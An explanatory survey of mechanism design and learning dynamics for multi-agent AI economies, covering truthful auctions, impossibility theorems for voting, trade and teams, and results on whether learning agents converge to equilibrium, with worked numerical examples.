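# Incentive compatibility, adaptation and stability in multi-agent AI systems

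## What it means for a system of agents to be stable, adaptive and incentive-compatible

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs, called agents, that share an environment and affect one another's results. In a growing number of these systems, agents working for different owners trade goods, bid for computing time and split up jobs for pay. Designers need rules for these dealings that keep working while the agents learn and newer models replace them. A system is incentive-compatible if no agent can do better by misreporting what it knows or by departing from the rules. It is adaptive if its behaviour changes with experience. It is stable, loosely speaking, if that change does not severely harm its performance, though the word has several meanings. Researchers have proved results about each property and about some combinations, but there is no general theorem on whether a system can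 have all three at once. The known results come from separate models, each with assumptions that a designer may be able to relax.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call the linked digital markets in which AI agents deal with one another a "sandbox economy". They classify such economies by origin (built on purpose or grown as companies deploy agents) and by permeability (how much the sandbox economy and the human economy affect each other). They think the present course leads to a very large, highly permeable economy that nobody planned. In one of their scenarios, two personal assistants try to book the same holiday lodging for the same date. One user cares most about the beach and the other about public transport. The assistants bargain until one gives way in return for a payment it can spend on its user's other requests. This works well if both assistants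 report honestly how much their users want the lodging, but an assistant that expects compensation for giving way has a reason to exaggerate.

Small versions of this economy already exist. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let agents buy and sell their belongings for a week, with no human approving any deal. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel runs, each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model. Comparing items that sold in more than one run, Anthropic estimated that the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market with a median price of $12. The rules were the same throughout, but who benefited depended on which agents took part. In an open market, the mix of agents keeps changing. Mousicos (2026), in *Agentic AI*, takes the success of Meta's Muse agent as a sign that consumers want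 agents to make their purchases, even if retailers may not want agents on their sites.

### Types, mechanisms and equilibrium

In economics, an agent is anything that chooses among actions and for which some results are better than others. An AI agent is usually a language model plus ordinary software that keeps it running and on task. An agent's type is its private information, such as what an item is worth to it, what a job would cost it or what it is able to do. A mechanism, such as an auction, voting rule or contract, is a set of rules that turns what agents report or do into an outcome and payments. The definition goes back to Leonid Hurwicz, who, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), described a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection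 of messages.

To predict what agents will do under a mechanism, theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) calls a plan incentive-compatible when it is an equilibrium for agents to report their private information honestly and to obey instructions about actions that others cannot easily monitor. Honesty and obedience are both problems when AI agents hire one another. In *Diagon* (2026), an experimental labour market, each agent posts tasks from its own principal and submits sealed bids to do other agents' tasks. The contract guarantees the winning bidder half its bid, which protects it from a client that will not pay but also weakens its reason to do the work well.

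A plan can look fair and still not be incentive-compatible, because it rewards a false report. In Myerson's example, an object is worth either 0 or 80 to its seller and either 20 or 100 to a buyer, each with probability one half, and each trader knows only their own value. A mediator proposes a trade whenever the buyer's stated value exceeds the seller's, at the price halfway between the two. If a seller who values the object at 0 reports this honestly, he sells for 10 to a buyer who values it at 20 and for 50 to one who values it at 100, an average gain of 30. If he claims it is worth 80 to him, he loses the first sale but makes the second at a price of 90, and his average gain rises to 45.

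### Payments that make the truth the best report

Other rules remove the temptation altogether. Suppose agents A, B and C want the same hour of computing time, which is worth 10 to A, 7 to B and 4 to C. Each submits a sealed bid in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their true values, A wins, pays 7 and gains 3.

A could not do better with a different bid. Any bid above 7, whether 8 or 12, wins A the hour at a price of 7, while a bid below 7 gives the hour to B and cuts A's gain to zero. B could win only by bidding above 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to it, a loss of 3. C would lose 6 in the same way.

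The argument does not depend on these numbers. The highest rival bid sets the price an agent faces, and the agent's own bid decides only whether it buys at that price. Overbidding changes the result only when the price falls between the agent's value and its bid, and then the agent buys at a loss. Underbidding changes the result only when the price falls between the bid and the value, and then the agent misses a profitable purchase. So truth is best whatever the others do, and economists call such a mechanism dominant-strategy truthful. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, gives the condition in general form. Let F be the rule that maps reports to outcomes (payments included), let θᵢ be agent i's true type, and let r stand for everybody else's reports. Then

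uᵢ(F(θᵢ, r), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(F(θ′ᵢ, r), θᵢ)

must hold for every true type θᵢ, every false report θ′ᵢ and every r. The last clause matters most for a changing system. If a cleverer program replaces B tomorrow, or if B begins to bid at random, A's best bid for this hour is still 10.

The second-price auction is a special case of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973. It applies to any choice among outcomes, as long as an agent's gain is its value for the outcome minus what it pays. Agents report how much each outcome is worth to them, and the mechanism picks the outcome y with the highest welfare, meaning the total value to all participants. Each agent then pays for the harm its presence does to the others. Write V₋ᵢ(x) for the total reported value of outcome x to everyone except agent i. Agent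 i's payment is

pᵢ = maxₓ V₋ᵢ(x) − V₋ᵢ(y),

which is what the others could have had without agent i, minus what they get with it. In the auction above, B would have had the hour, worth 7, if A had stayed away, and with A present the others get nothing, so A pays 7. B and C displace nobody and pay nothing. If there were two hours for sale and each agent could use only one, A and B would both win, each would keep out C, and each would pay 4.

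Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy here. After payment, an agent's net gain equals its own value for y plus everyone else's reported value for y, minus a term that its report cannot influence. When the agent reports truthfully, the mechanism chooses y to maximise the sum of these two values, so a false report cannot increase the agent's net gain.

### Beliefs and the revelation principle

Bayesian incentive compatibility is a weaker requirement. It holds if telling the truth is an agent's best choice on average, given the probabilities of the others' types and assuming the others are truthful too. For example, suppose two agents bid in an auction where the winner pays its own bid, and each agent's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. An agent that bid its full value would gain nothing by winning, so both bid less, and in equilibrium each bids half its value. If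 the agents instead report their values to a program that bids half of each reported value, neither can gain on average by lying, because half its true value was already its best bid. The outcome is the same as before.

That construction illustrates the revelation principle, which states that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is another mechanism with the same outcome in which agents report their types and truth is an equilibrium. Myerson proves that the principle also holds when agents' actions are hidden. A mediator works out how each participant would have misreported and disobeyed under the original rules, then recommends the resulting actions, so participants gain nothing by deceiving the mediator. A theorist who wants to know what any set of rules can achieve therefore needs to examine only the truthful mechanisms.

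A mechanism that is incentive-compatible under one set of beliefs may stop being so under another. This can happen to the halving program when the agents change. Suppose a new rival's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 6 and 10, and the program still bids half of each reported value. If an agent with a value of 8 reports 8, the program bids 4, and the agent wins half the time and gains 2 on average. If it reports 10, the program bids 5, and the agent wins every time and gains 3. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, raises this danger for buildings and cities, where agents from many vendors come and go and nobody can defend one set of probabilities about the future. Dominant-strategy mechanisms avoid the problem because their guarantee does not depend on agents' beliefs.

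### Learning and regret

So far the agents have known their best strategies. An agent that has to find its strategy by trial needs a different yardstick, and the usual one is regret: how much worse a learner did than the best single fixed choice in hindsight. If aₜ is the learner's action in round t and bₜ what the others did, then its regret after T rounds is

R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ u(a, bₜ) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ).

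Suppose A bids in 100 auctions for items it values at 10 each. Bids are whole numbers, and the winner pays its own bid. The highest rival bid was 4 in 60 rounds and 7 in the other 40. Bidding 5 every time would have won 60 rounds and earned 5 in each, for a total of 300. Bidding 8 every time would have won all 100 rounds but earned only 200. If A actually earned 240, its regret is 300 − 240 = 60, or 0.6 per round.

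A no-regret learner is one whose average regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the other agents do. One simple method that achieves this keeps a weight on every possible bid, raises the weights of the bids that would have earned more in the last round, and draws the next bid at random in proportion to the weights. The guaranteed upper limit on its average regret halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. In a second-price auction an agent doesn't need a learning method, because if it bids its value it has no regret from the first round.

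However, the measure holds the rivals' past bids fixed, even though rivals that learn would have bid differently if the agent had. Bids can also keep changing when the measure is low for every agent.

### Three places where adaptation happens

Adaptation is a change of behaviour in response to experience. It can happen in the agents, the rules or the make-up of the population, and different theorems apply to each.

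Agents adapt when they revise their own strategies. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), language-model agents learn what to bid for steps of a larger job while the underlying model stays frozen. The paper describes a problem with PPO, a common algorithm for training by trial and reward. The algorithm compares each profit with a running average of earlier ones. When competition stiffens, a higher bid earns less than that average whether it loses or wins at a thin margin. Training therefore lowers bids just when the agent needs to raise them. A learning agent may move steadily away from its best strategy, and a theorem that assumes no-regret learning would not cover it.

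A mechanism adapts when its rules change in response to what agents do, as when a seller uses today's bids to set tomorrow's minimum price. A truthful bid can then raise the price the bidder pays later, even if bidding truthfully is the best strategy for today's auction alone. Software now searches for new rules too. In *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves* (United Nations University, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala describes programs that test millions of possible rules, and warns that in adaptive systems "what was proven yesterday might not hold tomorrow".

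A population of agents can adapt by replacing some of its members. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which language-model agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task. Each new agent receives a fixed bid slightly above those of its competitors, so that the system has to try it at least once. Agents that contribute to success accumulate wealth and serve as templates for new ones, while bankrupt agents are removed. Because agents don't choose their bids, they have nothing to misreport, and incentives work only by affecting which agents survive. The market's rules are also fixed. According to *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), humans still write them, though one of the researchers would like future agents to propose revisions.

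### Three meanings of stability

Stability may mean that the system converges to a fixed point, where the agents' strategies or the prices stop changing. It may mean that the system returns to its earlier state after a disturbance, such as a large bidder leaving a market. Or it may mean that performance stays above a bound, for example that welfare never falls below half of the best possible, whether or not strategies and prices converge.

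A system can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose A's bid in the second-price auction keeps moving between 8 and 12 while B bids 7 and C bids 4. The bids never converge, but A wins the hour every time and welfare stays at its maximum of 10. Now suppose A bids 0, B bids 11 and C bids 4. B wins and pays 4. A could win only by paying 11 for something worth 10, so A does not gain by changing its bid, and neither does anyone else. The bids are settled in a Nash equilibrium, even though truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, but the hour goes to the wrong agent and welfare is only 7. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes the general problem that the revelation principle guarantees one good equilibrium but does not rule out bad ones. Which equilibrium a group of learning agents reaches depends on how they learn.

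Real markets show the same separation. Tomašev and colleagues take the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading set off a sudden collapse in American share prices, as a warning for agent economies. Prices recovered most of the loss the same day, so the market returned after the disturbance, but the recovery didn't help anyone who had sold at the bottom. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, tested convergence by repeating classic double-auction experiments, in which buyers and sellers both post prices, with language models in place of people. Prices approached the market equilibrium more slowly than in human markets or failed to approach it, and the goods were less likely to go to those who valued them most.

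### Two traditions with one ancestor

A complex adaptive system consists of many agents that adapt to one another, and their joint behaviour cannot be inferred from any one of them. Phenomena that appear only at the level of the whole system, such as a market price or a crash, are called emergent. In the market that Qi and colleagues built, agents formed working sequences of planning, execution and checking, although none had instructions to organise the others.

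The study of such systems and the theory of mechanisms both draw heavily on a 1945 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argued that the central problem of an economy is to use knowledge scattered among many people, and that prices solve it without anyone gathering the knowledge in one place. Myerson describes Hurwicz as the leader among those who studied this problem mathematically, first by comparing institutions as means of communication and then, in 1972, by asking whether people have any incentive to communicate truthfully. Qi and colleagues draw on the same essay through the computer scientist Eric Baum, whose "Hayek machine" let simple routines pay one another, so that economic pressure determined which of them survived.

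Mechanism designers and complex-systems researchers then took up different questions. Ghoroghi calls mechanism design "game theory run in reverse" because the designer chooses a desired outcome, assumes that the agents will play an equilibrium, and works back to rules under which that outcome is an equilibrium. Designers usually leave out how the agents reach the equilibrium, and there are proven limits on whether learning agents can. Complex-systems researchers start with agents that never stop adjusting, and ask what patterns form, how long they last and what breaks them, including whether protection against one kind of shock leaves a system more exposed to another. Tomašev and colleagues are closer to this second view. They describe agent economies as deeply non-stationary, because each agent's behaviour changes the conditions for the others, and add that no party may be able to see the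 whole system and that even identifying the equilibria can be hard. However, models of this kind often include no private information, so they cannot be used to test whether an agent could have moved the whole system to a different state by strategically misreporting what it knows.

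## What fixed rules cannot combine even when nobody adapts

Theorems about voting, trade and teamwork show that a designer must give up something else desirable to get incentive compatibility, even when the rules are fixed, each agent's type stays the same, and every agent already plays its best strategy.

### Choosing without payments

Suppose five agents that share a server vote on which day to close it for maintenance. The day with the most votes wins, and ties go to the earlier day. Two agents prefer Monday and two prefer Tuesday. The fifth prefers Wednesday, then Tuesday, then Monday. If it votes honestly, Monday wins the tie, which is its worst outcome, but it can make Tuesday win by voting for Tuesday instead.

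Other voting rules have the same weakness, as Gibbard proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite showed independently soon afterwards. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers any rule that picks one of at least three outcomes from the agents' rankings without using chance. If agents may rank the outcomes in any order and every outcome can win, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for everyone only when the rule is a dictatorship, in which the same agent's favourite always wins. With only two outcomes, majority voting is truthful.

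Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* derives the theorem from an older one by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Under a truthful rule, an agent that changes the outcome from x to y must have switched from ranking x above y to ranking y above x, because otherwise it would gain by lying in one of the two cases. Such a rule yields a collective ranking, which compares two outcomes by moving both to the top of every agent's list and seeing which one wins. This ranking respects unanimous preferences, and how it orders any two outcomes doesn't depend on how agents rank the others. Arrow had proved that, with three or more outcomes, only a dictator's ranking has both properties. More elaborate procedures don't help, because Gibbard proved his result for games with any kind of move, not only for ballots.

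Restricting the preferences agents can have avoids this impossibility. When agents choose a temperature for a shared building, and each likes a setting less the further it is from the agent's ideal, no agent gains by misreporting if the rule picks the median report. An agent that wants the building cooler than the median can move the median only by naming a temperature above it, which makes the building warmer. Novikov treats the use of money as another such restriction, because Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments make honesty optimal only when an agent's gain is its value for the outcome minus what it pays.

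Even with payments, a designer cannot pursue every goal. Nisan cites Kevin Roberts's theorem that if agents may attach any values to three or more possible outcomes, the only truthful rules are those that maximise a weighted sum of the agents' values, plus fixed bonuses for particular outcomes. This excludes, for example, a rule that always protects the worst-off agent.

### One buyer and one seller

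A mechanism is budget-balanced if the payments among the agents add up to zero, so that it needs no subsidy and leaves no surplus. Balance is much harder to achieve when both sides of a deal have private information than in the auction for computing time, where the winner paid a seller who had none.

Suppose an item is worth s to its seller and b to a buyer. Each person knows only their own value, and each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Trade creates a gain of b − s, so it is worthwhile when b exceeds s. If every worthwhile trade took place, the expected gain would be 1/6, counting pairs that don't trade as zero.

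Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments would bring about all these trades, but at a loss, because the buyer pays s and the seller receives b. If s is 0.4 and b is 0.6, somebody else has to supply the missing 0.2, which equals the whole gain from the trade. Nisan shows that these are the only payments that make truth-telling a dominant strategy, bring about every worthwhile trade, and require nobody to pay when there is no trade.

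*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that the problem remains even if a mechanism only has to be Bayesian incentive-compatible. The proof assumes that the buyer's value b and the seller's value s are independent, that each can fall anywhere in some interval, that the intervals overlap, and that traders care only about their expected gain in money. Under these assumptions, no mechanism can be Bayesian incentive-compatible, budget-balanced, efficient and individually rational. Efficient means that trade happens exactly when b exceeds s. Individually rational means that no trader, knowing its own value, expects to lose by taking part.

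In the uniform case, an efficient rule has a buyer with value b trade whenever the seller's value s is below b, which happens with probability b. By reporting a slightly lower value, the buyer could get the deal meant for a buyer with that value while valuing the item slightly more. To make honest reporting the buyer's best choice, the rule must let its expected gain rise with its value at a rate equal to its probability of trading. A buyer with value 0 must not lose, so a buyer with value b must gain at least b²/2, which averages 1/6. By the same reasoning, a seller must gain at least (1 − s)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together they must gain at least 1/3 on average, but the trades create only 1/6, so an outside party would have to add at least another 1/6.

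Without a subsidy, the rules must exclude some trades. To keep agents honest, the rules have to leave them some gains, which economists call information rents, and every trade adds to these rents. A trade between a buyer with value b and a seller with value s raises the rents of all buyers with higher values, a share 1 − b of buyers, and of all sellers with lower values, a share s of sellers. If d is the gap b − s, the trade creates d in value and adds 1 − b + s, or 1 − d, in rents. Trades with large gaps can cover the shortfall on trades with small ones, but the budget balances only if the average gap among completed trades is at least 1/2.

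When every worthwhile trade happens, the average gap is only 1/3. The cheapest way to raise it is to drop the trades with the smallest gaps. If trade happens only when the gap is at least c, the average gap is c + (1 − c)/3, which reaches 1/2 at c = 1/4. The density of the gap at d is 1 − d, so the best achievable expected gain is

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1, which equals 9/64.

That is about 84 per cent of the ideal 1/6. Seven in sixteen worthwhile trades do not happen, but they are the least valuable.

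A simple bargaining game shows this limit. A buyer and a seller each name a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. If the good is worth s to the seller and b to the buyer, then in equilibrium the seller asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2b/3 + 1/12. When s is 0.4 and b is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade even though the buyer values the good more. Each side shades its price to get a better deal if they trade, and accepts the risk of losing the sale.

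### What the lost trades depend on

The loss can be larger than in the uniform case, but Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that for any two independent distributions, the best feasible mechanism keeps at least half of the ideal gains. They also constructed cases where it keeps barely more than half. Previously, the worst-case share was known only to lie between 0.317 and 0.736.

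However, both the best mechanism and the equilibrium of the bargaining game depend on the distributions. Liu and colleagues cite a result by Hagerty and Rogerson that, under some technical conditions, a balanced mechanism in which truth is a dominant strategy and nobody ever loses by trading has to use a price fixed in advance, or drawn at random without regard to the reports. In the uniform case, a fixed price of 1/2 produces an expected gain of 1/8, so making honesty independent of beliefs lowers the gain from 84 to 75 per cent of the ideal.

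A broker that runs the market for its own profit reduces the gains from trade further. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in the uniform case its best policy is to allow trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. Expected gains fall to 1/12, half the ideal, and the broker keeps half of what remains. The owner of a marketplace for AI agents would have the same incentive if traders had nowhere else to trade.

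Relaxing an assumption can bring trades back:

- **Participation.** Myerson and Satterthwaite note that earlier work by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had achieved efficiency, Bayesian incentive compatibility and a balanced budget together, though some traders expect to lose once they know their values. A platform could use such a rule if agents had to commit before learning what each item was worth to them.
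- **Market size.** In a large market each trader has almost no influence on the price, and so almost no reason to misreport. Gresik and Satterthwaite explain that the inefficiency disappears in the limit.
- **Attitudes to risk.** Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, find that two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently risk-averse. That may be little help with software that maximises expected profit.
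- **Possible values.** If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 brings about every worthwhile trade. Allowing even a tiny chance of values in between makes full efficiency impossible again, but the same price still loses very little.

Ghoroghi applies the theorem to negotiations over who should pay for renovating a building, and concludes that the useful question is which property to relax and what would be lost by relaxing it.

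### Teams that share what they produce

The trade theorem is about hidden information, but hidden actions also cause problems. Suppose two AI agents work on a job together, and the client can see the result but not each agent's contribution. Each unit of effort from either agent adds 12 to the value of the result. An agent that supplies effort e spends e², for instance on computing time. More effort is worthwhile until its marginal cost, 2e, reaches 12, which happens at e = 6. If both agents supply 6, the result is worth 144, each agent spends 36, and welfare is 72.

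If the two agents split the value equally, each bears the full cost of its own effort but keeps only half of the value it adds, so each stops at e = 3. The result is worth 72, each bears a cost of 9, and welfare falls to 54. An uneven split doesn't solve the problem, because a larger share for one agent means a smaller share for the other.

More complicated sharing rules fail as well. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) proved that if pay depends only on total output and always adds up to it, efficient effort cannot be a Nash equilibrium. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004), a set of notes on that paper, gives a full proof, and the numbers above illustrate its main idea. Suppose both agents supply 6. An agent that cut back to 5 would save 36 − 25 = 11, and output would fall by 12. To deter it, its pay must fall by at least 11. But nobody can tell which agent cut back, so both agents'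 pay must fall by at least 11. Total pay must then fall by at least 22, but with a balanced budget it falls by only 12.

An outside party can supply the rest of the penalty. Suppose it takes the output and pays each agent the output's full value minus a fixed 72. If both agents supply 6, each receives 72 and the outsider breaks even. If output falls by 12, the outsider pays the agents 24 less in total and gains 12. If output rises by 12, it loses 12. Each agent now receives the full value its own effort adds, so an effort of 6 is its best choice whatever the other does. Holmstrom saw this as a new role for the principal and a reason why firms that partly separate ownership from labour may do better than partnerships.

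Holmstrom's own scheme is simpler. It pays each agent 72 if output reaches 144 and nothing otherwise. An agent that cut back would save at most 36 on effort and lose the 72, so efficient effort is an equilibrium. Novikov points out that zero effort can be one too. An agent whose partner does nothing would have to spend 144 on effort to earn 72. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, also observes that the outsider profits when output falls short, and so has an interest in failure.

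Rasmusen shows that a team can do without an outsider if its members are sufficiently risk-averse or have enough to lose. When output falls short, the team fines one member at random and divides the money among the rest. Total pay still equals output, but the risk of being fined deters everyone from slacking. Another remedy is better monitoring, since a client that can observe each agent's action can pay only for the prescribed one. AI agents' activity logs might make this easier than it is with people, though a log of how long an agent worked may reveal little about the quality of its work.

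### Why these are not theorems about adaptation

None of these proofs involves learning, rule changes or the replacement of agents. The theorems on trade and teams concern only whether a suitable equilibrium exists. The properties that conflict are honesty or obedience, efficiency, a balanced budget and, in trade, voluntary participation. Stability and adaptation are not among these properties, so the theorems do not prove that a system cannot be stable, adaptive and incentive-compatible at once.

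Suppose, for example, that the price stays fixed at 1/2 while new agents replace the old ones, and that buyers' and sellers' values now lie between 1 and 2. Every buyer would accept the price and every seller would refuse it, so trade stops. Truthful reporting is still a dominant strategy, but the gains from trade have fallen to zero, and the market is no longer stable in the sense of keeping its performance above a bound. Changing the price could revive trade, but then the rules would no longer be fixed.

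## Whether learning agents settle, and what can be guaranteed if they do not

A set of rules may have a good equilibrium that learning agents never reach. Even in simple games, agents that keep improving their own strategies can circle an equilibrium or drift away from it.

Take a client's agent that inspects some of a supplier's deliveries, and a supplier's agent that cuts corners on some of them. The more the client inspects, the less it pays to cut corners, and the fewer corners the supplier cuts, the less it pays to inspect. Let x be how far the supplier's rate of cutting corners lies above its equilibrium level, and y how far the client's inspection rate lies above its own. In suitable units, the client's payoff is xy and the supplier's is −xy, so the game is zero-sum: whatever one side gains, the other loses. In each round both agents take a small step in the direction that most improves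 their own payoff, a method called gradient learning. With a step size of 0.1, x becomes x − 0.1y and y becomes y + 0.1x. The square of their distance from equilibrium goes from x² + y² to

(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²),

so the distance grows by a factor of √1.01, or about half a per cent, every round. After 324 rounds it is five times as large. Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it. The client cannot inspect more than all the deliveries or fewer than none, so the rates eventually hit their limits, but they do not settle at the equilibrium.

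A small change to the method fixes the problem in this game. In the extra-gradient method, each agent takes a trial step, checks which direction would be best from there, then goes back and takes its real step in that direction. The factor becomes √0.9901, and the distance shrinks to a fifth in the same 324 rounds. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists this among several methods that provably converge in zero-sum games, but other games are harder.

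### Agents that do not know one another's payoffs

Both methods are uncoupled, meaning that each agent uses its own payoffs and what it sees the others do, but not the others' payoffs. This is realistic for agents with different owners. In 2003 the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule of a broad kind leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) sets out the proof, which uses a game like the following.

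Agents 1, 2 and 3 each choose between servers P and Q. Agent 1 earns 1 if its server differs from agent 2's, agent 2 earns 1 if its server differs from agent 3's, and agent 3 earns 1 if its server differs from agent 1's. At least two agents always share a server, and one of them would gain by moving. In the only Nash equilibrium, each agent chooses P with probability 1/2.

Suppose agent 1's reward for being on P while agent 2 is on Q rises from 1 to 1.5. Agent 1 is willing to randomise only if both servers give it the same expected reward. If agent 2 chooses P with probability q, this requires 1.5(1 − q) = q, so q = 0.6 in the new equilibrium, while agents 1 and 3 stay at 1/2. But agent 2's own rewards have not changed and it does not know agent 1's, so it follows the same learning rule in both games.

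A rule that leads to equilibrium must leave the agents there once they arrive. So when agents 1 and 3 are at 0.5, agent 2's rule must leave its probability unchanged at 0.5, at 0.6 and, by the same reasoning, anywhere in between. In the original game, if agent 2 is moved slightly away from 0.5, its rule therefore does not return it. The same is true of agents 1 and 3.

This rules out stability in the sense of return to equilibrium after a disturbance. Let xᵢ be agent i's probability of choosing P and Fᵢ the rate at which its rule changes that probability. How small disturbances evolve depends on the Jacobian, the table of derivatives ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ at the equilibrium. Each eigenvalue of the Jacobian corresponds to one pattern of disturbance, which dies out exponentially if the eigenvalue's real part is negative. The eigenvalues add up to the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries ∂Fᵢ/∂xᵢ. These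 entries are all zero because no agent reacts to its own displacement, so the real parts add up to zero and cannot all be negative.

The theorem covers smooth rules that stay the same over time, involve no chance and have no memory beyond the current strategies. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses it as a guide to which of these restrictions a successful rule must drop. Hart and Mas-Colell later showed that chance and two rounds of memory are enough to reach a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, in every game that has one. Under their rule, an agent repeats its action if no agent changed its action between the last two rounds and its own action was a best response. Otherwise it picks an action at random. With only one round of memory, an agent playing a best response would have to repeat its action in case everyone else was playing one too, and the search could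 get stuck. The second round lets the agent see that somebody has changed action, so it can start picking at random as well. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) notes that some rules lead to outcomes with the highest possible welfare even though each agent sees only its own past actions and payoffs.

Random search is slow. Thirty agents with two actions each have more than a billion combinations to try. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016) proved in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* that no uncoupled rule avoids this problem in general. In the worst case, the number of rounds needed to come within a small fixed distance of equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of agents, even if a small fraction of them may act as they like. This bound comes from the amount of information the agents must exchange about their payoffs, so faster computers would not help.

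Games in which learning agents fail to settle may be rare. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, studied games that have a pure equilibrium and in which no agent is ever indifferent between two of its actions. In all but a small fraction of these games, agents reach a pure equilibrium by following a simple rule. In each round, every agent either switches to its best response to the previous round or, with some probability, keeps its current action. The fraction of games in which this rule fails shrinks exponentially as the number of agents grows.

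The theorem requires the number of actions per agent to stay well below the square root of the number of agents, so it does not apply to a dozen bidders choosing among hundreds of prices. It does not limit how long convergence takes, and it gives every possible ordering of preferences equal weight, whereas auctions and markets produce only particular kinds of game. A designer who controls the rules can look for ones under which simple learners converge, rather than rely on the game being typical.

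### Equilibria that form a loop

Telling the agents one another's payoffs would not completely solve the problem. Milionis and colleagues proved that in some games, whatever the agents know, a learning rule fails if it is deterministic, has no memory, and is continuous, meaning that similar strategies lead to similar next steps. Their example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose Nash equilibria form a six-sided closed loop.

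The equilibria form a loop, while the space of all possible strategies has no holes. A continuous rule therefore cannot move every starting point onto the loop while leaving the loop's own points in place, just as a rubber sheet cannot be pressed onto its rim without tearing if the rim stays still. From some starting points, the agents must cycle, end up somewhere that is not an equilibrium, or leave an equilibrium they had reached.

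*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out how much this proof depends on its assumptions. The game is degenerate, meaning that its payoffs contain numerical coincidences that almost any small change would destroy. The theorem also uses a demanding definition of convergence, which requires every equilibrium on the loop to stay fixed and the loop as a whole to attract the agents. If converging to a single chosen equilibrium were enough, the agents could do so in every game by the trivial rule of moving straight towards a Nash equilibrium picked in advance.

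Degeneracy matters less if the goal is only an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. Milionis and colleagues showed that in a region of games around their example, no rule of this kind converges even to approximate equilibria. With payoffs between 0 and 1, their proof works for ε up to about 0.09. A game drawn at random has a positive, though perhaps small, chance of falling in that region.

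Loops also occur in games that more closely resemble the training of machine-learning systems. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) constructs a zero-sum game in which two agents each set three numbers between 0 and 1, and the payoff is a quadratic function of all six. The game's local equilibria, where neither agent can improve its payoff, to a first approximation, by a small adjustment, form a loop of six edges plus one isolated point. No continuous, deterministic learning rule can leave all of these equilibria fixed and also make the whole set a stable destination from every starting point. This result covers the extra-gradient method, which does settle in the inspection game, and versions of gradient learning with momentum or changing step sizes. It also holds for an entire region of similar games. It does not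 exclude rules that use chance, make sudden jumps, settle on one selected equilibrium or keep moving along the loop.

### How hard an equilibrium is to compute

The rule of moving straight towards an equilibrium requires agents to already know where the equilibrium is. To make this flaw precise, Biggar and colleagues call a rule locally tractable if a computer can work out each step in time polynomial in the size of the game. If the straight-line rule were locally tractable, one could compute a single step, extend it into a line and search the line for an equilibrium. They prove that searching a line is easy, so this would be a fast way to solve any game.

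Theorists doubt that a fast method for finding Nash equilibria exists. Finding an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD, so a fast method would put all of PPAD in P, the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that this is impossible. Biggar and colleagues obtain a similar result for a second, more elaborate rule, assuming that two other classes, NP and RP, differ. They also prove that, unless PPAD equals a smaller class called CLS, no locally tractable rule can both converge in all games and have an easily computed measure of its own progress.

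It is still unknown whether every locally tractable rule fails in some game. The known difficulty of computing equilibria does not settle this, because a rule made of easy steps could take exponentially many of them. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every locally tractable rule does fail in some game unless P equals PPAD. They explain that this may be hard to prove because the usual technique would be to query a supposed counterexample at various points and deduce the equilibrium from the answers, but an adversary can answer any polynomial number of queries without revealing anything useful.

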